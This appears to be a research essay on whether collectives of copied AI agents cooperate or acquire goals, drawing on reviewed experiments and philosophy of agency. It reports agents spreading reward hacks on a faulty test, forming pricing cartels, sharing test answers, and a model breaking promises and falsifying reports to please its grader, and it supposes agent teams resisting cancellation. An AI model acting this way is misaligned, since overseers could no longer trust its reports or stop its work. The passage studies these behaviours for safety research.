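The strongest evidence that agents influence each other's conduct comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. Agents were forbidden to write code just to pass that test and were told to report any task they could not complete.

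Experiments 1 to 14 all used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the agents were copies. Each agent saw the others' work in a record of what its "teammates" had submitted, but the agents were not told in any condition that these teammates ran on the same model.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% cheated when it showed only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after researchers planted one cheater.

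Agents may copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance signals that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them a method that works. To separate these explanations, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, so the method probably matters too.

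The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. So sharing weights and seeing the others' work are not enough to make cheating spread.

These experiments show social influence, which includes conformity and learning from others. They do not show cooperation, because a cheating agent was trying to get its own work accepted and gave up nothing for its teammates.

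### Do copies cooperate when they know they are copies?

Only one of these studies told agents they were facing themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a 20-round public goods game. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players share it equally.

With four players, each contributed point returns 0.4 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. Under Hamilton's rule, unrelated players should contribute nothing, but members of a clone should contribute everything because their relatedness is 1 and 1 × 1.2 − 0.6 is positive.

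In the first two studies, Long and Teplica paired different models rather than copies: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. The prompts also told models to value the common good, to maximize their own payoff, or neither. In the first study, telling models that they were playing themselves generally made three of the four contribute less if they had been told to value the common good, and more if they had been told to maximize their own payoff. Llama 4 showed no clear pattern.

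The third study used four real copies of each model and told them the truth in half the conditions:

| Model | Told to value the common good | Told to maximize its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | up to about 2.5 points more per round when told | no significant difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | up to 1.5 points more | significantly less |
| Qwen3 | more in the first five rounds | up to 2.5 points more |
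| GPT-4o | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Knowing that the other players are copies can therefore change how much a model contributes, but it doesn't consistently make models cooperate. The game is also an imperfect test of cooperation, because a selfish player may contribute early to encourage the others and then stop. Contributions in a single-round game, where the others have no chance to reciprocate, would be better evidence of cooperation.

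Agents can also work together because it benefits each of them. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximize its own profit. Agents that could talk privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even agents that couldn't talk at all matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Such a cartel benefits its members at the customers' expense, so it is not evidence that any agent would accept a loss for the others.

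### Helping one another outside the laboratory

In June 2026, agents taking a timed test at OpenAI left questions and answers on a public wiki for others taking the same test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames from this episode. The data identify usernames but not models, so it is unclear how many of the agents were copies of one another.

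Simple copying explains much of what made the agents seem organized. They gathered on certain pages, used similar names and developed a common vocabulary. In one simulation, agents have no goal and do not judge which pages are useful. An agent choosing a page to join starts a new one 26% of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and goes to that page. Under this rule, 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% of the real pages.

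The simulations explain where agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they worded their notes, so a common vocabulary is weak evidence of a common purpose. But the simulations assume that agents write notes and do not explain why the agents shared their answers, so the study doesn't rule out that they were trying to help one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in a separate incident in July 2026, some of about 1,200 OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the "collective". The agents ran on more than one model and sometimes came into conflict, so the incident is evidence that some agents took risks to help the group, but not that they all shared one purpose.

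### Can a group do what one agent would do?

If a group worked as a single agent, it would use what all its members know. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options and dividing the relevant facts among each group's members. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and only one member knew each decisive fact. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

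Another Anthropic experiment came closer to showing a group with a common project. In it, 45 agents received the same prompt, a shared forum and the task of finding security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and began to specialize in different kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing, measured by the amount of text produced, and was free to search more of the code. In the areas that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

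This experiment shows that agents with the same prompt can divide up work. Anthropic did not remove a specialist or block a successful method, so the experiment doesn't test whether the rest of the group would adapt and keep pursuing the same outcome.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) uses information theory to distinguish a team from agents that merely run in parallel. One sign of a team would be that members compensate for each other. Suppose two agents have to choose numbers that add up to 10. If they choose 3 and 7 in one trial and 6 and 4 in the next, their individual choices vary while the total stays the same. Agents that merely had the same dispositions or conformed to each other would tend to choose the same number. A statistical pattern still can't show what produced it, so a researcher would also need to change one agent's choice and see whether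 the other responded.

### Why these experiments do not test the theorems

The theorems are about selection over generations, but in these experiments the weights never changed and no researcher gave successful groups more successors. Watching four copies play 20 rounds can show how one group behaves, but it can't show how selection would change such groups over generations.

Copies that fight therefore do not contradict the result for clonal groups. Cooperation between copies does not confirm it either, because they may have learned to cooperate from human writing or from their prompts.

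Vaid's experiments include one small test of inheritance. After an agent had seen an accepted cheat, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes and worked on a new problem. The fresh agent cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record. The notes passed on little of whatever made cheating spread within a team.

### A direct test

An experiment could test whether groups of copies meet the theorems' assumptions closely enough for the predictions to hold, though it could not test the mathematics itself. A researcher could use a single-round version of the four-player public goods game with 1,000 groups of four copies. All the copies would have the same weights, and each would receive a short strategy text that its successors inherit. Half the texts would be instructions to contribute all 10 points, and the other half would be instructions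 to contribute nothing.

The researcher would vary the mix of texts in each group and the score that determines how many successors each copy leaves. In uniform groups, which stand in for clones, all four copies would have the same text, while in mixed groups the texts would be assigned at random. Each copy would leave successors in proportion to either its own score or its group's average score. Using the group average removes competition within the group. The successors of uniform groups would form new uniform groups, and those of mixed groups would be shuffled.

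If the copies follow their texts, the share of contributors should change from 50% to these values in one generation:

| | Successors depend on own score | Successors depend on group average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Mixed groups | 38.5% | 52.9% |

In uniform groups, contributors score 16 and non-contributors score 10. In mixed groups, a contributor has on average 1.5 contributors among its three mates, so contributors average 10 while non-contributors average 16. If members of a mixed group share its score equally, contributors average 13.75 and non-contributors 12.25. Contributing should therefore spread in every case except mixed groups whose members compete with each other.

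The researcher would need to select whole texts. If training instead rewarded each copy's actions according to that copy's own score, even uniform groups could learn to contribute nothing, as in the earlier two-copy example. A control population whose successors were chosen at random would show how much of the change was due to chance.

In later generations, the researcher could test more of the theory by letting the texts vary through random edits and checking whether each text's change in frequency equals its covariance with group success, as link V requires. Deliberately improving the texts would spoil this check by mixing design with selection.

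After many generations, the researcher could change the obstacles, for example by removing one member or making the usual division of work impossible. If the copies reorganized and kept up the group's output, that would be evidence of flexible pursuit. The theorems don't predict this result, because selection could also produce groups that do well only under the conditions in which they evolved.

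## Would passing the test give an AI collective goals of its own?

Passing the test would not by itself give an AI collective a goal. It would show that selection favours whatever makes the collective successful, but a successful collective need not be aiming at success. The argument for the opposite view has four steps:

1. The copies pass the test, so the six links hold with the collective as the agent.
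2. Selection therefore shapes the collective as if it were maximizing some quantity.
3. Anything that selection shapes in this way has that quantity as its goal.
4. The collective therefore has a goal of its own.

An imaginary firm runs 1,000 teams that answer customers' complaints. Each team is made up of three copies of one model that follow the same written playbook. A team gets successors in proportion to the complaints it closes, and they inherit its playbook with occasional random edits. These teams are close to clonal groups, so we can grant the first step and examine the others.

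### What "as if" leaves open

The second step requires a history of selection. On the first day, the teams already meet the conditions for the links, but their playbooks are still the ones an engineer wrote. Selection has shaped the teams only after playbooks have varied and better ones have replaced worse ones over many generations.

The quantity in the second step is a team's expected number of successors. The number of closed complaints can stand in for this number only while the firm keeps its rule, and the rule may not capture what the firm wanted. A team can close a complaint by solving the customer's problem or by sending replies so tiresome that the customer gives up.

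Gardner and Grafen describe the group as a maximizing agent only by analogy. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends such analogies as aids to prediction. Gardner points out that biologists studying rabbit population cycles sometimes treat the number of rabbits as having an imaginary part, in the mathematical sense, because it makes the cycles easier to analyse, without concluding that imaginary rabbits exist. Similarly, the theorem establishes when biologists may predict a group's traits from its interest, and such predictions don't require the group to want anything.

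### Why animals need not want fitness

The philosopher Samir Okasha, who analysed the links together with Paternotte, examined this way of speaking in the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to a review by the philosopher Robert Wilson, Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent, as when biologists describe a cactus's spines as its strategy for surviving, from treating natural selection itself as the agent. Okasha defends the first in suitable cases but thinks the second often leads to confusion.

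The third step of the argument is tempting partly because it is easy to confuse what selection favors with what the selected teams want. In AI development, the people doing the selecting do have goals, but the teams they select need not share them, just as cows bred for milk don't share the farmer's desire for it.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, also distinguishes why a behaviour evolved from what produces it in the animal. When a honeybee worker eats another worker's egg, biologists may say she "wants" the colony to rear the queen's sons instead, as shorthand for why the behaviour evolved. Okasha thinks the worker's nervous system is too simple, and her behaviour too rigid, for her to literally want this, and that she is only following hormonal impulses.

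An animal's goal can differ from the benefit that selection favoured. Freshwater plankton, for example, swim up and down each day, and experiments with artificial lights can show that they are responding to brightness. According to Okasha, the evolutionary benefit is probably something that goes along with brightness, such as avoiding predators. Following the light keeps the plankton safe in the lake, but it could lead them towards a predator in a tank with a badly placed lamp.

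Selection does not favor one such mechanism over another if they produce the same results. If half the plankton follow the light and the other half detect predators directly, but both swim at the same depths and survive equally well, the covariance between fitness and the genes for either mechanism is zero, so neither spreads. If following the light uses less energy, it will spread, even though it involves no awareness of predators or reproduction.

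Being able to think about reproduction doesn't make it an animal's goal either. People understand where children come from, and many use contraception.

A playbook can work like the plankton's response to light. Suppose copies follow a playbook rule to answer every message within a minute, and the playbook spreads because quick answers close more complaints. The copies don't need to care about complaints or successors. If the firm began to reward slow and careful answers, the teams would keep answering within a minute until selection or an engineer changed the playbook.

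### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that biologists can call an organism an agent only if it has unity of purpose, which means that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. Parasites can break this unity. An ant infected with a liver fluke still forages for its own benefit by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing benefits the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep. A biologist who treated the infected ant as one agent would misunderstand its behavior.

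Selfish members can break a group's unity in the same way, so Okasha, in his book, counts a group as an agent only if it resembles a superorganism. Robert Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires and are still agents, so it is hard to say how much disunity would stop a group from being one.

This is a good objection to using unity of purpose as a sharp boundary, but it doesn't support the third step. A collective that passes the biological test has a high degree of unity, because selection within it does not favor traits that serve other ends. But unity concerns what traits are for, and every trait of a honeybee worker could serve the same end without her having any idea of it.

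### Goals as selected functions

Whether the third step is true depends on what it takes to have a goal. On one account, the goal of a behaviour is the effect for which selection favoured it, which makes the step true almost by definition. The complaint teams would then have the goal of closing complaints, or of leaving successors.

Okasha notes that biologists normally attribute functions to particular traits and goals to the whole animal. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is.

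The larger problem is that this account makes the argument's conclusion trivial. If "goal" means only "what selection favoured", the fourth step restates the second. It gives us no reason to expect the teams to look for a new way of closing complaints when the old one stops working. People who ask whether an AI system has a goal usually want to know whether it would do that.

### Goals as the best prediction

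For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an agent is anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", meaning that we can predict much of what it does by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) states a similar idea mathematically. It compares a detailed model of a group's members with a simpler model that treats the whole group as a single decision-maker. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model still correctly predicts what happens, including when someone intervenes to change part of the system.

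Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic's only objective is to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor's only objective is to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Suppose one action earns 2 and another earns 5. An accurate critic predicts 2 and 5, so the actor takes the second. If the first action starts to earn 8, the critic changes its prediction and the actor switches. Neither part has the objective of obtaining reward, but they prove that, in a one-step version, the pair can validly be described as a single agent maximizing reward.

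They also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent. When countries used median voting, the error was 88.6% smaller than if they had predicted no change. When a random citizen decided for everyone, it was 9.3% larger. Whether a country behaved like one agent therefore depended on how it made decisions, which the biological test does not examine.

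Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to every outcome, so this approach has to exclude such empty cases. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently when the rest of the system works differently. They prove that a group cannot be such an agent if its members' rules for acting stay the same however the rest of the system changes, provided the simpler model keeps every distinction in what the group observes.

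On this account, teams with a fixed playbook would have no goal, even if fifty generations of selection had made the playbook excellent. It would be different if the playbook required copies to find out what the firm currently counts and change their methods accordingly. Both kinds of team could pass the biological test, so the third step fails on this account too.

### Goals as inner representations

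Okasha doubts that behaviour alone can settle what a system's goal is. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, but it isn't pursuing anything. Spiders of the genus *Portia* seem to plan the long detours they make to reach prey, losing sight of it on the way, but experiments found that they follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see.

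A more promising idea, according to Okasha, is that a system with a goal has an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause its behaviour. The system might compare this state with how things are now and act to reduce the difference. The representation doesn't have to be conscious.

Okasha describes the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's test for animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make that food unappealing to it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit, but if it stops, its behaviour depends on whether it still wants the food.

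The firm could try something similar by announcing that complaints closed with a refund no longer count. A team that keeps offering refunds is following a habit, while one that finds other ways to close complaints is behaving as if it represents the outcome. The firm would still have to check that the copies were not just following the announcement as a new instruction.

Each copy might represent the outcome internally, or the team might keep a shared file with a target of 500 closed complaints, a running count, and a rule that sends copies wherever the shortfall is largest. The file would then guide the team even if no copy considered the total.

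In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The count, the target and the rule arguably meet these conditions in a very simple form. List regards successful prediction as good evidence that something is an agent, but not as what makes it one.

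### Goals from joint judgement

Philosophers who study human groups have a different reason for thinking that a group can have aims of its own. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, uses the discursive dilemma, in which a group's reasons support a conclusion that its members reject.

In one of Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure would work, and the loss of pay is bearable.

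| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee thinks a different condition is unmet, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But for each condition, two of the three think it is met. If the company votes directly on the sacrifice, it rejects it while accepting all the conditions that would justify it. If the company votes on each condition and adopts the conclusion that follows, it accepts a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

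List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic procedure, whether this way of counting votes or another, can solve such problems in general. Pettit concludes that a group can follow its members' views on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it can't be sure of doing both.

The same dilemma arises over time. A group may accept the three reasons at earlier meetings and later find that a majority dislikes the decision that follows from them. According to Pettit, many groups give priority to consistency, and these groups have minds of their own. The group's judgement still depends entirely on how its members vote, but we can't work out its view on the pay rise from their views on the pay rise alone.

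Copies of a model could face this dilemma, but only if they disagree. Three copies with the same weights and the same information would probably vote alike. If each had read different reports, they could vote as the three employees did, and a team that voted on reasons would do something each copy would reject on its own. The team would have a goal in Pettit's sense only if it also kept a record of its judgements and let them govern what it did next.

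Joint judgement requires no history of selection, so this account does not support the third step. A team could pass the biological test without ever voting or keeping a record.

### A model that followed its grader

A weaker version of the third step may still be true. Selection or training might make a system more likely to pursue the quantity it is selected for. The best evidence for this comes from training a single model.

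In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model try to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

A model that wants to help users and a model that wants a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues further trained two copies of the model, from the same stage of training, on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how far the model favours what the grader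 rewards over what the leaders want. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the work.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
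|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model also sided with the grader increasingly often, on average, across 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its responses to disagreements between other authorities changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account, reports that the promise result also appeared in a second honesty test, where the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences.

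Changing the belief changed the behaviour, which is good evidence that the late stage represented what its grader wanted and acted on it. The result also counts against the third step as it stands, because reward had shaped the early stage too, yet that stage was far less sensitive to what the grader wanted. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a model pursues reward.

The experiment doesn't reveal the model's ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

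It also isn't evidence about a collective, because each model worked alone. If many copies of the late-stage model ran together, each might try to please its own grader. That could put them in conflict, like the copies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma that learned from their own scores.

### Whose goal would it be?

The fourth step claims that the group's goals would be its own, and the theorem gives this claim little support. When group members are clones, the best outcome for each member is also the best for the group. Gardner's example is a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium. A biologist can treat the cell as an agent maximizing its inclusive fitness, or treat the whole body as an agent fighting an infection, and both lead to the same predictions. So if a clonal group passes the test, that is no reason to expect it to have a goal that its members lack.

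A team of copies could turn out in one of three ways. Every copy may hold the goal, as would happen if each copy of a reward-seeking model sought reward. The collective alone may hold it, as in the actor-critic system. Or there may be no goal beyond the task someone has set.

Imagine that the complaint teams seem to be trying to keep themselves running. The firm could look for the source of this behaviour by changing one thing at a time:

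| Change | Every copy holds the goal | Only the collective holds the goal | No goal beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | the team tries to continue | the team tries to continue | the team stops |
| Run one copy without the team's records and rules, then cancel its task | the copy tries to continue | the copy stops | the copy stops |
| Keep the records and rules, replace the copies with a different model, then cancel the task | the team probably stops | the team probably tries to continue | the team stops |

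Voting separately on each reason for a decision could produce the case in the middle column. Suppose a team's rule is to continue if customers are still waiting, money remains, and the firm has not forbidden further work. Three copies with different information could each think a different condition fails, so each would stop if it were alone. But each condition would pass by two votes to one, and the team would continue. To tell whether this was a goal or an accident of one vote, the firm would have to see whether the team kept finding ways to continue as circumstances changed.

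These comparisons can mislead. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others, so a copy might hold a goal only when it believes it belongs to a team. The firm should therefore also test a single copy given convincing but false evidence that it has teammates. Models also sometimes recognize tests, and some in the o3 study chose the user's side because they reasoned graders would reward it. The firm could borrow the study's method and give two sets of copies opposite beliefs about what keeps a team running.

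### Goals without the biological test

Judging by firms, a collective can have goals without passing the test. Employees are mostly unrelated and compete for pay and promotion, so a firm meets neither condition of the 2009 theorem. Yet economists often predict what firms do by assuming that they maximize profit. List argues that if we can't explain an organization's behaviour as a whole without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. This can be true even if its members disagree about what it should do.

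The objection that a firm's goals are just those of its managers is plausible when one person makes all the decisions. It is less plausible when a board votes on reasons and is bound by its earlier judgements, because the board may then reach a decision that no manager favours. According to List, pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and workers on strike may act together and share an intention without forming one.

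An AI collective could be organized like a firm, with different models each rewarded for its own results. It would then fail the biological test for the same reasons a firm does. It could still have goals under the prediction, representation or joint-judgement accounts if it had lasting records, a way of reaching decisions, and the means to act on them. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) raises the related concern that groups of language models could reach decisions that contradict the output of any single model, which safety tests on one model at a time would miss.
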